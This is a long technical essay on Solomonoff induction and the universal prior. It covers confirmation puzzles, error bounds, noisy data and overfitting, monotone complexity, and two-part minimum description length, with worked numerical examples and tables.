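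The disagreement is limited, however. Any program that translates between the two notations must contain $n$, so the choice of notation changes the total log loss by about $K(n)$ bits at most. If emeralds stay green, the grue speaker loses about 25 bits at emerald $n$ and predicts as well as anybody after that. She also can't give a high prior weight to a break at every $n$, because on any machine the weights of the possible breaks total at most 1. She still can't tell from these limits in advance that her notation is the wrong one.

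### Black ravens and universal laws

"All ravens are black" covers infinitely many cases, and some well-known methods always give it probability zero. Pierre-Simon Laplace treated the proportion of black ravens as an unknown number, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely beforehand. After $n$ ravens, all of them black, his rule gives the next one a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$ of being black. The probability that the next $m$ are all black is $(n+1)/(n+m+1)$, which falls to zero as $m$ grows. So however many black ravens have been seen, the rule still gives probability 1 to a raven of another colour eventually turning up.

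The philosopher Patrick Maher proposed avoiding the problem by assuming a finite population. Rathmanner and Hutter work out an example with a million ravens. After 1,000 observations, all of black ravens, Maher's method still gives a probability of only 0.1 per cent that all million are black.

Laplace's prior spreads its weight over a continuum, so every exact proportion has probability zero, and no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Putting half the prior weight on "exactly 100 per cent black" solves the problem for that proportion, but not for others someone might want to confirm, such as that a coin is exactly fair or that a die shows a six exactly one time in six. The universal prior gives every computable proportion a positive weight, with the most going to simple ones such as 1 and 1/2.

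| Method | Next raven not black, after 1,000 black ones | All later ravens black |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 1 in 1,002 | 0 |
| Half the prior weight on "all black" | 1 in 1,004,004 | 99.9 per cent |
| Universal prior $M$ | about $2^{-K(1000)}$, up to a constant factor | tends to 100 per cent as the record grows |

The last entry has a short proof. As $n$ grows, $M(1^n)$ never rises and never falls below $2^{-k}$, where $k$ is the length of a program that writes 1s forever, so it converges to a positive value. The probability that the next $m$ ravens are all black is $M(1^{n+m})/M(1^n)$. Once $n$ is large, the numerator and denominator are both close to that value, so the ratio is close to 1, whatever $m$ is. Laplace's method fails here because the probabilities it gives to a non-black raven, $1/(n+2)$ at each step, add up to infinity.

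The law "all ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so a white sock seems to support it. Rathmanner and Hutter accept this but argue that the support should be tiny, because things that are neither black nor ravens are so common. They show that the probability $M$ assigns to the law tends to 1 under any computable way of sampling objects, as long as no raven of another colour can appear. They leave open whether $M$ gives a raven and a sock the right relative amounts of support.

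Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was slowly turning long before Einstein's general relativity explained the full effect, and philosophers have asked how something already known can confirm a new theory. In Hutter's account, the order of discovery makes no difference, because $M$ includes every computable hypothesis from the start and weights each one by its complexity, whether or not anybody has thought of it yet. A theory that merely stores the old observations has to be about as complex as they are, so it has a low weight.

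### What makes observations similar

The definition of $M$ contains only programs and their lengths, with no measure of distance between observations. Two observations are similar under $M$ if a single short program accounts for both, so that describing them together takes many fewer bits than describing each on its own. For example, the first and second thousand digits of pi agree in about one place in ten, as two random strings would, but one short program writes both. Once the record is long enough to outweigh the length of that program, $M$ can predict later digits from earlier ones.

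For a long continuation $y$ of a record $x$, Hutter gives the approximation

$$M(y \mid x) \approx 2^{-K(y \mid x)}$$

where $K(y \mid x)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $y$ when it has $x$ as an additional input. A continuation is likely if it is easy to describe to somebody who already has the past. He warns that the formula is useless for a single next bit, since a program of a few bits can write either a 0 or a 1. For that case we need the full ratio $M(xy)/M(x)$.

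*The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives an example from physics. The law of gravitation implies that apples on planets in other galaxies fall as they do here. Nobody can check this yet, but everybody believes it, because one law for all apples is simpler than a law for ours and separate laws for the rest. If the shortest account of the evidence treated distant planets as an exception, the resemblance between the apples would not justify this belief.

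A version of the error bound shows how much the past can contribute. If $h_t$ is the error at step $t$, measured with the square roots mentioned earlier, then after $n$ observations

$$\sum_{t=n+1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}[h_t \mid x_{1:n}] \le \big(K(\mu \mid x_{1:n}) + K(n)\big)\ln 2$$

up to an added constant. In the original bound, the limit is the complexity of the source. Here it is the part of that complexity that the past has not yet supplied, plus a small term for the length of the record.

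Hutter considers a camera that sends the same picture forever, where the picture takes a million bits to describe and counts as a single observation. The original bound allows a total error of about 693,000, which is too large to be useful. After the first picture, a program of a few bits can describe the rest of the source by repeating that picture, so the total error still to come is small. If the source will later switch to something unrelated, past observations help little in describing it, and $K(\mu \mid x_{1:n})$ can be almost as large as $K(\mu)$.

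David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that inductive reasoning relies on the assumption that the future will resemble the past. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that the bound does not assume this, because it also covers sources that change abruptly. It contains a term for how much the future departs from the past. Their point seems right, but nobody can calculate that term beforehand because it depends on the unknown source, so the bound gives only a conditional answer to whether tomorrow will be like today.

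### Does the argument assume what it should prove?

The error bound requires a source with computable probabilities. Schmidhuber considers this a very weak assumption, arguing that nobody could even specify an environment that violated it. Hutter uses the regret bound to weaken it further. For example, a coin's chance of heads may be a number that no program can compute. Laplace's rule is a short program that gradually learns this chance from the tosses. The loss of $M$ exceeds that of Laplace's rule by at most a constant, so $M$ learns it too. The argument also needs a universal machine chosen before the data arrive, since changing the machine can change the bound by a constant, and it allows unlimited computation, because no program can compute $M$.

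Hume objected that we can defend induction only by pointing to its past success, which is an inductive argument. The no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning are a mathematical form of this objection. If all possible data sets are equally likely, every learning method does equally well on average. The next bit is then as likely to be 0 as 1, even after a million 1s.

Solomonoff's prior avoids this result because it treats programs, not data sets, as equally likely. It therefore favors short descriptions, which Rathmanner and Hutter see as a fundamental justification of Occam's razor. A critic can reply that Solomonoff introduced this preference by choosing to be indifferent between programs. Rathmanner and Hutter reject indifference between data sets as absurd, given how much structure we find in the world. Few people would disagree in practice, but this argument relies on experience, so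 it does not answer Hume's objection to induction.

Hutter also defends the universal prior on its performance. Any other weights for the hypotheses that a short program can compute improve the error bound by at most a constant for any source. A cleverer method would still make errors on complex sources. For example, sequences of 100 arbitrary bits followed by zeros each have a complexity of little more than 100 bits, and every predictor loses at least 100 bits on average over all of them.

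Simplicity plays a smaller part in the proof than this dispute suggests. Dominance holds for a mixture with any positive weights $w_\nu$, with $\ln(1/w_\mu)$ replacing $K(\mu)\ln 2$ as the bound on the total error. There are infinitely many hypotheses and only finitely many programs of any given length, so if the weights have a finite total, sufficiently long programs must get very small ones, even if the weights weren't chosen to favor short programs. The proof does need the source, or some good predictor of it, to have positive weight.

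Schmidhuber, who also studied priors broader than $M$, concludes that Occam's razor is "a natural by-product of a computability assumption", and he counts this in the razor's favour. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg agrees that the preference for simplicity comes from such an assumption, but in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016) he argues that the theory does not justify the razor. In his view, what its defenders call simplicity is better understood as an inductive assumption of effectiveness, meaning roughly that the data come from something an algorithm can describe. Hume could then ask what justifies that assumption.

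Sterkenburg's criticism is convincing against the claim that the mathematics alone shows simple theories to be more probable. It has less force against the regret bound, which holds on every sequence, whatever its source. But that bound only compares $M$ with other predictors, so it allows $M$ to do badly when every computable predictor does.

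## Exact and approximate matching in Solomonoff's mixture

A single wrong bit removes a deterministic program from the sum for $M$, but real observations are noisy. Thermometers drift, camera sensors add speckle, and people make mistakes when copying tables. A program that encoded a good law of physics but output exact readings would therefore drop out of the sum almost at once.

The deterministic programs that remain after a long noisy record all reproduce its noise. Such a program can still contain the law, together with a description of where the data depart from it.

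### A rule and its exceptions

Suppose a record of 1,000 bits looks random, and somebody finds a 50-bit rule that gets 900 of them right. The rule alone contributes nothing to $M$. It becomes an exact program when combined with a list of the 100 places where it is wrong and an instruction to flip those bits.

The length of the list depends on how one writes it. A number between 1 and 1,000 takes about ten bits, so numbering all 100 places would take 1,000 bits and save nothing. But a list like that also records the order of its entries, which doesn't matter here. It is cheaper to state how many exceptions there are and then which of the possible sets of that size is the right one. With $k$ exceptions, the whole description takes

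$$L = 50 + \log_2 1001 + \log_2 \binom{1000}{k}$$

bits. The middle term, about 10 bits, states $k$, which can be anything from 0 to 1,000. The last term picks out one of the $\binom{1000}{k}$ sets of $k$ places. The figures below leave out the few bits for the flipping instruction.

| Bits the rule gets right | Bits to pick out the exceptions | Whole description | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 60 | 940 |
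| 900 | 464 | 524 | 476 |
| 700 | 876 | 936 | 64 |
| 550 | 987 | 1,047 | −47 |
| 500 | 995 | 1,055 | −55 |

A rule that is wrong three times in ten is still strong evidence of a pattern, because it saves 64 bits, and coin flips would produce a saving that large with probability below $2^{-64}$. If the rule gets only 550 bits right, the match is worthless, because writing the data out literally takes 47 fewer bits than using the rule. The rule has to get about 637 bits right before it saves anything.

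A match of 550 bits out of 1,000 gets no credit because the 50 bits for naming the rule correct for the number of rules that could have been tried. Coin flips agree with a single rule fixed beforehand in 550 or more places less than once in a thousand tries. But there could be as many as $2^{50}$ rules of 50 bits, and the best of that many unrelated rules would get about 626 bits right by luck. If the rule went on being right 55 per cent of the time, it would start to get credit after about 7,800 bits, when the description using it would become shorter than the data.

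The table also assumes that the exceptions have no pattern. If the rule is wrong at every tenth place, a short instruction can replace the 464 bits used to list the exceptions. A rule that gets 900 bits wrong is nearly as useful as one that gets 900 right, because a program can flip every bit it predicts and then list the 100 exceptions.

### One program for each way the noise could fall

A program that combines a rule with a finite list of exceptions can reproduce 1,000 observed bits, 100 of which break the rule. It then predicts that every later bit will follow the rule, because its list has run out. This forecast is strange, since the end of the record is no reason to expect the exceptions to stop. $M$ also contains programs in which the exceptions continue, and these correspond to probabilistic hypotheses.

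One example is the hypothesis that the data follow the pattern 0101..., except that each symbol has a one in four chance of being wrong. A program for it can begin with $k$ bits of instructions and then read two more input bits for every symbol it writes. The program is deterministic given its full input, because it writes the wrong symbol if both of those bits are 1 and the right one otherwise.

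Now let the data be 0111, so that the third symbol is wrong. To write four symbols, the machine reads eight bits after the instructions, and there are 256 ways to fill them in. Three of the four possible pairs give a right symbol and one gives a wrong symbol, so $3 \times 3 \times 1 \times 3 = 27$ of the 256 produce the data. Each of these is an exact program of $k+8$ bits. Their total weight is

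$$27 \times 2^{-(k+8)} = 2^{-k} \times \frac{27}{256} = 2^{-k} \times \left(\frac{3}{4}\right)^3 \times \frac{1}{4}$$

The factor $2^{-k}$ is the prior weight of the hypothesis, and the rest of the product is the probability the hypothesis assigned to the data. We excluded each of the other 229 programs at its first wrong symbol. We obtained the probability of the data under the hypothesis by counting only exact matches.

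The family of programs also makes the right forecast. Each of the 27 surviving programs can continue with any of four pairs, three of which give 0 as the fifth symbol and one of which gives 1, so the family assigns 0 a probability of 3/4. The family keeps three quarters of its weight if the symbol is 0 and one quarter if it is 1. Bayes' rule would multiply the weight of the probabilistic hypothesis by the same factors.

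For probabilities that are not multiples of a quarter, the machine can treat the incoming bits as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. The hypothesis $\nu$ divides this range into intervals, one for each string of a given length, and the interval for $x$ has width $\nu(x)$. The machine writes each symbol as soon as the digits read so far determine it. If the digits are random, the number falls in the interval for $x$ with probability $\nu(x)$.

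For the 1,000-bit record, we can use a hypothesis that combines the 50-bit rule with an unknown error rate, which it estimates from the errors so far by Laplace's rule. This hypothesis gives every record with $k$ errors the probability

$$\frac{1}{1001 \times \binom{1000}{k}}$$

The family's log loss is the sum of the last two terms in the formula for $L$. With 100 errors, its total weight is therefore about $2^{-524}$, the same as for the list of exceptions. But the family also assigns probability to further errors, so it gives the rule's next symbol a probability of 901/1,002, or 89.9 per cent.

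If the rule had been right only 550 times, its own forecast would be 55 per cent. The family would then have only about $2^{-47}$ times the weight of the programs that copy their input to their output. Unless some other program did better than both, $M$ would give the next symbol a probability close to 50 per cent.

Programs with a finished list remain in the sum, but they have to specify where the errors end, so they are rules that change at a fixed step. They lose their small share of the weight when another error occurs.

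### Two ways of grouping one sum

The same grouping works for every hypothesis at once. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, consider a universal machine whose programs all consist of two parts. A self-delimiting codeword $I(i)$ selects one machine $T_i$ from a list of all machines that read and write one bit at a time without erasing output. The remaining bits $p$ are the input for that machine. The sum for $M$ then splits into

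$$M(x) = \sum_i 2^{-\text{length}(I(i))} \sum_{p \,:\, T_i(p) = x*} 2^{-\text{length}(p)} = \sum_i w_i\, \nu_i(x)$$

where $p$ again runs over minimal inputs. The inner sum is the probability that $T_i$, fed with random bits, produces output beginning with $x$. This is a semimeasure, $\nu_i(x)$, and the weight in front of it is $w_i = 2^{-\text{length}(I(i))}$. Every semimeasure that a program can approximate from below appears somewhere on the list, apart from possible differences in the value for the empty string.

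$M$ and a universal mixture have been known since 1970 to agree up to constant factors. This is enough to bound total loss, but it constrains a single prediction only loosely. If the mixture is always between half and twice $M$, its conditional probability for the next bit can still differ from that of $M$ by a factor of four. Wood and colleagues prove that program sums and universal mixtures form the same class, except for their values on the empty string. The $M$ of every universal machine of this kind equals some universal mixture on all other strings, and every universal mixture equals the $M$ of some such machine on those strings.

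The expression above proves the first half. The proof of the converse builds a machine from a mixture. It splits each weight into powers of two and gives the hypothesis a codeword for each power. A hypothesis with weight 5/8, for example, gets a one-bit codeword and a three-bit codeword, because 5/8 = 1/2 + 1/8. After reading either codeword, the machine runs that hypothesis on the rest of its input. This works for any positive weights that a program can approximate from below and whose total is at most 1.

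The empty string is a minor exception. Every output begins with it, so $M$ gives it probability 1, while a universal mixture includes some semimeasures that give it less than 1.

The predictor can therefore be defined using either exact programs or probabilistic hypotheses. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, an introductory dialogue, describes the method as Bayesian updating on a mixture of all computable probability distributions. Other accounts describe programs that are discarded if their output doesn't match the data. The two descriptions can give identical predictions if the mixture also includes semimeasures and its weights correspond to the universal machine. Changing the weights of the hypotheses amounts to changing the universal machine.

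The theorem does not extend to every predictor with the dominance property behind Solomonoff's error bound. In the output of a universal machine, the probability that a string of length $n$ has no continuation is at least a constant times $2^{-K(n)}$, because a short addition to any program can make it stop after $n$ bits. Wood and colleagues construct a semimeasure that dominates all the others but has no missing probability at its first symbol, so no universal machine has it as its $M$. They leave open whether $M$'s additional structure improves its predictions.

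### The charge of overfitting

A statistical model overfits when it fits random quirks in the data used to build it and so predicts new data badly. A curve with enough bends can pass through every point on a noisy graph, but it will usually predict the next point worse than a smooth curve that only passes close to them. Since only programs that reproduce the data exactly count towards $M$, contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, have asked whether Solomonoff induction also overfits.

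*More and Less than Solomonoff Induction*, a forum essay, raises the problem for versions with limited resources. It points out that people often do better with a simple model they know to be wrong than with a complicated one that has been right every time. They ignore most of their data and accept a model that gets some of the rest wrong. A predictor that considers only exact programs seems unable to do either, and finding even one such program for a large body of real data may be hopeless.

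Some critics extend the charge to the full theory. They imagine a predictor that watches the world through a digital camera. Each picture contains random speckle that is irrelevant to almost anything that will happen next, but the predictor has to reproduce all of it. The critics say Solomonoff induction requires a perfect fit first and considers simplicity only afterwards. They compare it to PNG, an image format that preserves every pixel and shrinks photographs rather little. JPEG makes much smaller files by discarding detail that viewers hardly notice, and the critics argue that good prediction likewise keeps the pattern and discards the noise.

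The defenders answer that a program can use the pattern and still reproduce the data exactly. A JPEG file plus a list of corrections, for example, describes the original picture exactly. Suppose a picture takes 8 million bits to write out, its pattern takes 1 million, and the corrections take 5 million. A program that contains the pattern and the corrections is then 2 million bits shorter than one that stores the picture whole. Both programs have to encode the noise, so the bits needed for it don't favour the program that ignores the pattern.

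A program can also store old noise without it affecting the forecast. An overfitted curve bends to fit old errors, so those errors affect its predictions, but the programs in a probabilistic hypothesis's family read fresh input for each new error. Some programs reuse old noise, for example by repeating the first picture's speckle in every later one. They need extra instructions to do so, and the mixture excludes them when the next picture has different speckle.

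In the discussion below *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction*, one commenter tests this with a bet on a fair coin. Heads wins 1 point and tails loses 1.000001 points, so a predictor should accept only if it assigns heads a slightly higher probability than tails. The commenter suspects that a Solomonoff predictor would accept infinitely often. But Solomonoff's error bound implies that the expected number of acceptances is finite, because each one requires an error of at least 0.00000025 in the probability of heads or of tails. If the fair-coin hypothesis takes 10 bits, the expected number is at most about 110 trillion.

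Another commenter there seems right to say that full Solomonoff induction does not overfit, but a version with limited resources can. The full version has room for both the noise and the pattern, whereas any capacity the limited version uses on irrelevant detail is no longer available for the pattern.

### What a closer fit is worth

The list of exceptions treats a prediction as either right or wrong, but scientific theories often differ in how far their predictions miss. The defenders point out that larger errors take more bits to describe. In their example, theory A is 100 bits longer than theory B but 5 per cent more accurate. If this means that B's errors are 5 per cent larger, describing them takes $\log_2 1.05$, or about 0.07, extra bits per observation. A makes up for its extra 100 bits after about 1,420 observations, and another 95 give it about 100 times the weight of B.

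This arithmetic is correct if each theory comes with a probability distribution for its errors, and the width of that distribution fits the theory's actual errors. Making a distribution 5 per cent wider spreads the same probability over 5 per cent more values. Each error then takes $\log_2 1.05$ more bits to encode on average, whatever the shape of the distribution, as long as the resolution of the readings is much finer than the errors.

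The defenders illustrate code length with binary numerals, in which 3 has two digits and 10 has four. This is only a rough guide. The numbers 20 and 21 both have five digits, so a 5 per cent improvement may save no digits on a particular reading, and plain numerals are not self-delimiting.

Other assumptions about the errors give different answers:

| How the theories code their errors | A's gain per observation | Observations to recover 100 bits |
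|---|---|---|
| Each theory's distribution has the right width | 0.070 bits | 1,421 |
| Both use a normal distribution with B's width | 0.067 bits | about 1,490 |
| Both use a normal distribution ten times wider than B's errors | 0.00067 bits | about 149,000 |
| Yes-or-no predictions, 95 errors per thousand instead of 100 | 0.016 bits | about 6,200 |

If the instrument rounds its readings so coarsely that A and B always predict the same reading, A never catches up. $M$ includes each theory with every computable distribution of errors, so no single coding has to be chosen in advance. The distributions that fit best gain weight, and stating a width takes a fixed number of bits. For finely recorded measurements, 1,400 is a fair estimate, but it depends on the error model as well as on the two theories.

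The critics reply that scientists expect all their theories to be false if taken literally, since each one simplifies. A theory meant to be only roughly right has no chance of matching a long record exactly, while a worse theory padded with invented decimals, which the critics call "fake precision", has at least a small chance. Solomonoff induction would then, they argue, rate the padded theory as more likely to be true, although it is further from reality.

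Suppose a theory correctly predicts the first digits of every reading and treats all 100 values of the last two digits as equally likely. Encoding those two digits takes 6.6 bits per reading, or 332 bits for 50 readings. A rival that predicts all 50 readings exactly has to contain their last two digits, which also takes 332 bits, so it has no advantage on the past data. For the next reading, the rival predicts just one of the 100 values, and 99 other rivals of the same length predict the other values. Together, the 100 rivals give each value a probability of 1 per cent, as the first theory does.

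Each of these falsely precise programs combines the theory that allows for noise with one possible noise sequence. Any one of them will probably make a wrong prediction soon, but the mixture's prediction comes from their combined weight.

The critics are right that probability and closeness to the truth are different properties. The weight of a program that has matched the data depends on its length, not on how close the program is to the truth if it is false. Someone who wants a forecast close to the true value has to decide how to measure closeness, and can then use the probabilities from $M$ to choose the guess with the smallest expected error.

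Someone else may care only about a summary of the data, such as what a picture shows. The bound on loss still applies, because the dominance inequality holds when both sides are summed over all the records with the same summary. The total loss of $M$ on the summaries therefore exceeds that of any hypothesis $\nu$ by at most $K(\nu)$ bits. The speckle does not loosen this bound, provided that $\nu$ also gives probabilities for the full pictures.

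### Numbers that are nearly right

If a program predicts a reading of 3.15 and the instrument shows 3.14, Solomonoff's mixture excludes the program, just as it would if the program had predicted 900. The program is excluded because "3.14" and "3.15" are different strings, even though most people would call the prediction good.

The number of wrong bits would not measure closeness either. In four binary digits, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so these neighbours differ in every place, while 0 and 8 differ in only one. A program can avoid this problem by storing a numerical correction, such as "subtract 0.01", instead of a list of bits to flip. The length of the correction in bits depends on the code, and a good code gives short codewords to likely corrections. A hypothesis therefore needs an error model, which gives each possible size of error a probability.

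The next table gives the log loss in bits when the prediction is 3.15 and the instrument rounds to two decimals. Both error models are normal distributions, and the width is the standard deviation.

| Reading | No error model | Width 0.01 | Width 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.15 | 0 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 3.14 | program drops out | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 3.13 | program drops out | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 3.10 | program drops out | 18.2 | 4.4 |

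Writing out a reading between 0.00 and 9.99 takes about 10 bits. With either error model, a prediction that misses by 0.01 or 0.02 saves at least 6 of them. The narrower model does better when the errors are small, but a single reading of 3.10 takes 18.2 bits to encode under it. A hypothesis without an error model gets the best score when its prediction is exact, but one miss rules it out.

Ordinary statistics also bases its notion of closeness on an error model, though its users often leave the model unstated. If the errors have a normal distribution of fixed width, the loss is a constant plus a multiple of the squared error, so the line with the lowest total loss is the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. This is the line that the usual fitting method chooses. Regularised linear regression penalises large coefficients as well as squared errors. According to a comment below *More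 and Less than Solomonoff Induction*, it finds the most probable line if the errors and the coefficients both have normal distributions.

Some errors do not follow a normal distribution. If a typist copied the readings, 3.51 is a more likely mistake for 3.15 than 3.19 is, because people often swap adjacent digits. A misplaced decimal point turns 3.15 into 31.5. $M$ contains hypotheses that model these errors, and the errors in the record determine which hypotheses gain weight. The universal prior has no fixed scale on which 3.14 is close to 3.15, but it can learn one from data in which small errors are common.

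An error model can also protect a bad theory, because every reading that a simple theory fails to explain can be attributed to instrument error. Suppose the correct theory is 1,000 bits longer, but the simple theory needs 10 more bits per reading to describe the supposed errors. The simple theory has more weight until the 100th reading, when the two weights are equal. After 110 readings, the correct theory has $2^{100}$ times the weight of the simple one.

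## One best description or the whole mixture

In the twelve-bit example, the repeating rule has 128 of the 131 units of weight. A predictor that kept only this rule would make nearly the same forecast as the mixture with far less computation. Scientists often do something similar when they adopt one theory and drop its rivals. Whether it is safe to keep only one rule depends on how noisy the data are and on what counts as a description.

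### The shortest exact match

The monotone complexity $Km(x)$ is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with $x$:

$$Km(x) = \min\{\text{length}(p) : U(p) = x*\}, \qquad m(x) = 2^{-Km(x)}$$

The quantity $m(x)$ is the largest single term in the sum for $M(x)$. To predict a symbol $a$, we take the ratio $m(xa)/m(x)$, as we would with $M$.

If the example has no shorter programs than those listed, the shortest description of the twelve bits is 10 bits long. It stays at 10 bits if we add a 0 and grows to 16 if we add a 1, so the ratios are 1 and 1/64. These are close to the 98.1 and 1.9 per cent from $M$, but they add up to slightly more than 1, so they must be rescaled to give probabilities.

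In *Sequential Predictions Based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter studied how well this predictor works in general. Suppose a program of $k$ bits writes the whole endless sequence. Program lengths are whole numbers, so the ratio for the symbol that occurs is either exactly 1 or at most 1/2. Each time it is at most 1/2, the shortest program has grown by at least one bit, and it can never grow beyond $k$ bits. The ratio therefore differs from 1 at most $k$ times. $M$ lacks this property because it always keeps some weight for other continuations.

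Prediction also requires low values for the symbols that do not occur. With $M$, a high value for the symbol that occurs ensures this, because the predictions add up to at most 1, but $m$ can give two symbols a high value at once. Hutter builds a machine on which this happens for a very long time. In a small version, the codeword 000 makes the machine write 0s forever. Six other three-bit codewords each make it write 0s until some step from 1 to 6, and then 1s. The codeword 111 passes the rest of the input to an ordinary universal machine, whose programs we can ignore here.

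Suppose the data is an endless row of 0s. At the third step, five of the three-bit programs still fit, and one of them predicts a 1, so $M$ assigns 1 a probability of about 1/5. But the shortest programs for 000 and 001 both have three bits, so $m$ gives both symbols a ratio of 1, or one half each after rescaling. Under $m$, one program that predicts the wrong symbol is enough for a tie, however many programs of the same length predict the right one.

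With 64-bit codewords, the tie lasts for $2^{64}-2$ steps, about 18 billion billion. Over those steps, the probabilities $M$ assigns to a 1 add up to only about 44. This machine differs little from an ordinary one, because any ordinary program runs on it with 64 extra bits in front.

The values that $m$ gives to the wrong symbols add up to at most $2^k$, so they converge to zero on any computable sequence. For a sequence with a 500-bit program, however, this bound allows $2^{500}$ steps of the worst possible value. Hutter also proves a bound that grows only with the cube of $k$, but its machine-dependent constant can be exponentially large. In an earlier version of the work, *Sequence Prediction Based on Monotone Complexity* (2003), Hutter had called the behaviour on these symbols unclear.

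### What noise does to it

Noise causes a more lasting failure. The ratio $m(xa)/m(x)$ can only be 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. If a source writes a 1 with probability 3/8, the ratio for a 1 always differs from 3/8 by at least 1/8. Rescaling gives different possible values, including 1/5, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, but these have gaps too.

The gaps can lead to bad decisions. We can adapt one of Hutter's examples to a choice about the weather. It rains with a probability of 40 per cent each day. Going out without an umbrella brings a loss of 1 if it rains, staying at home a loss of 2/3 if it is dry, and carrying an umbrella a loss of 3/8 in any weather. The average losses are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.375, so somebody who knew the true probability would always carry the umbrella. Carrying it looks best only if the estimated chance of rain lies between 3/8 and 7/16. On any universal machine, the rescaled $m$ has no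 value between 1/3 and 1/2, so a person who relied on it would never carry the umbrella, and their average daily loss would be 6.7 per cent higher than necessary.

With only two possible actions, Hutter's result for an arbitrary machine is weaker. For some coin and some table of losses, the predictor chooses the worse action at infinitely many steps with probability at least one half.

Another of his machines shows that whole-number lengths are only part of the problem. Its programs start with a 1, after which it copies the remaining input to the output but holds back each run of 1s until the next 0 arrives. Let $x$ be $n$ coin tosses. A program needs $n+2$ bits to write $x$ and then a 0 (the opening 1, the tosses and the 0). It needs $n+3$ bits to write $x$ and then a 1, because another 0 has to release the 1. The rescaled $m$ therefore gives a 0 a probability of 2/3 and a 1 a probability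 of 1/3 at every step, although the coin is fair.

$M$ also counts the longer programs, in which two, three or more 1s come before the releasing 0. Their total weight is

$$2^{-(n+3)} + 2^{-(n+4)} + 2^{-(n+5)} + \dots = 2^{-(n+2)}$$

which equals the weight of the program for a 0. $M$ therefore gives each symbol one half. If wrongly guessing 0 costs 1 and wrongly guessing 1 costs 2/3, the best policy is always to guess 1, at an average cost of 1/3 per toss. The predictor based on $m$ always guesses 0 and pays 1/2.

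Hutter makes the machine universal by having it switch to ordinary programs when the input starts with a long row of 0s. If that row has 21 zeros, the probability that those programs disturb the result is about one in a million.

On this machine, $m(x)$ always equals either $M(x)$ or half of it, apart from the contribution of the ordinary programs. Although the two priors are this close, their predictions never converge. A prediction is a ratio of two values, so a factor of two in the numerator but not the denominator changes the prediction by the same factor. The factor does not shrink as the data grow, because every new toss adds longer programs that $m$ leaves out.

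Levin proved that $m$ stays within a constant factor of $M$ on every sequence that is random with respect to a computable source. In their standard textbook, Ming Li and Paul Vitányi concluded from this that choosing the continuation with the largest $m$ is eventually as good as choosing the most probable one. Hutter points out that this does not follow, because the constant factor would have to disappear. He still does not expect $Km$ to fail on data that occur in practice, where a mild extra assumption may be enough to make it work.

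Replacing $Km$ by $K$ makes prediction worse, and it can now fail even on noiseless data. A halting program for $n$ zeros must encode $n$, so its length grows without limit as $n$ does. The value $2^{-K}$ for a row of zeros therefore falls towards zero, while a source that writes only zeros gives every such row probability 1, so the dominance inequality fails. Hutter describes a universal machine on which $K(x0)$ is one bit larger than $K(x1)$ for every string $x$. On that machine, a predictor that picks the continuation with the smallest $K$ always predicts a 1, even after a million 0s.

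### A model plus the data given the model

The longer programs that $m$ discarded in the coin example all belonged to one probabilistic hypothesis, the fair coin. We can keep them together by letting a description name a hypothesis first and then the data:

$$L_2(x) = \min_\nu \big\{ K(\nu) - \log_2 \nu(x) \big\}$$

This is two-part minimum description length (MDL). $K(\nu)$ is the length of the model, and $-\log_2 \nu(x)$ is the length of the data in the code best suited to that model. $2^{-L_2(x)}$ is the largest term in the universal mixture over hypotheses, just as $m(x)$ is the largest term in the sum over programs. The hypothesis may contain any computable probability, so it can now include a 40 per cent chance of rain.

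Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, allow any countable list of hypotheses with positive weights $w_\nu$, of which $2^{-K(\nu)}$ is one choice. Their static predictor finds the best hypothesis for the past and uses its probabilities for the next symbol. Their dynamic predictor finds a new best hypothesis for each possible continuation and divides its product $w_\nu\,\nu$ by that of the best hypothesis for the past. Static prediction is very common in machine learning. For example, training a neural network with a complexity penalty and then predicting with only that network approximates it.

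Both predictors converge to the true probabilities with probability 1 if the true source $\mu$ is on the list. The limits on their total squared error are much larger than the mixture's, because they grow with $1/w_\mu$ and not with its logarithm:

| Length of the true model | Mixture, $\ln(1/w_\mu)$ | Dynamic, rescaled, $1/w_\mu + \ln(1/w_\mu)$ | Static, $21/w_\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 7 | 1,031 | 21,504 |
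| 20 bits | 14 | about 1 million | about 22 million |
| 100 bits | 69 | about $10^{30}$ | about $3 \times 10^{31}$ |

Better proofs could lower these figures only by a constant factor. Suppose there are 1,024 hypotheses of equal weight. One predicts 1s forever, and the others each switch to 0s at a different step, from step 1 to step 1,023. Suppose also that the true sequence is all 1s. At every step up to 1,023, one surviving hypothesis predicts a 0, and it has the same weight as each hypothesis that predicts a 1. The dynamic predictor therefore gives each symbol a probability of one half, and its total squared error reaches 511.5. The mixture adds up the weights of all the hypotheses that predict each symbol, so its total error is only about 1.3.

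Poland and Hutter find the same exponential growth when every hypothesis is a coin with a fixed bias. They consider this case tolerable because the total consists of many tiny errors. They call the switching-sequence example critical because a large error persists for a thousand steps. Other researchers have proved that the tolerable case is the rule for independent observations from one fixed distribution, provided the prior weights fall off fast enough.

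The dynamic ratio must keep the weights even after a long record. Suppose one hypothesis is a fair coin, with weight 2/3, and the other is a 1 followed by fair tosses, with weight 1/3. If the data begin with a 1, the two products $w_\nu\,\nu(x)$ are equal from then on. If a predictor drops the weights from the ratio and alternates between the tied hypotheses, its values alternate between 1/4 and 1, although the correct probability of the next bit is always 1/2.

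### Splitting one description into pattern and noise

For forecasting, then, the mixture is better whenever we can compute it. But it has no single component that we could call the pattern in the data. To learn which law the observations follow and how much of the record is accident, we need one description with two parts, one for the law and one for the accidental detail.

In *Meaningful Information*, Vitányi gives the example of describing astronomical observations by the laws of gravity, with suitable settings, followed by a list of measurement errors. He counts the laws as meaningful information and the errors as accidental. A string of coin tosses is usually its own shortest description, so it contains a lot of information, but none of it is meaningful in this sense.

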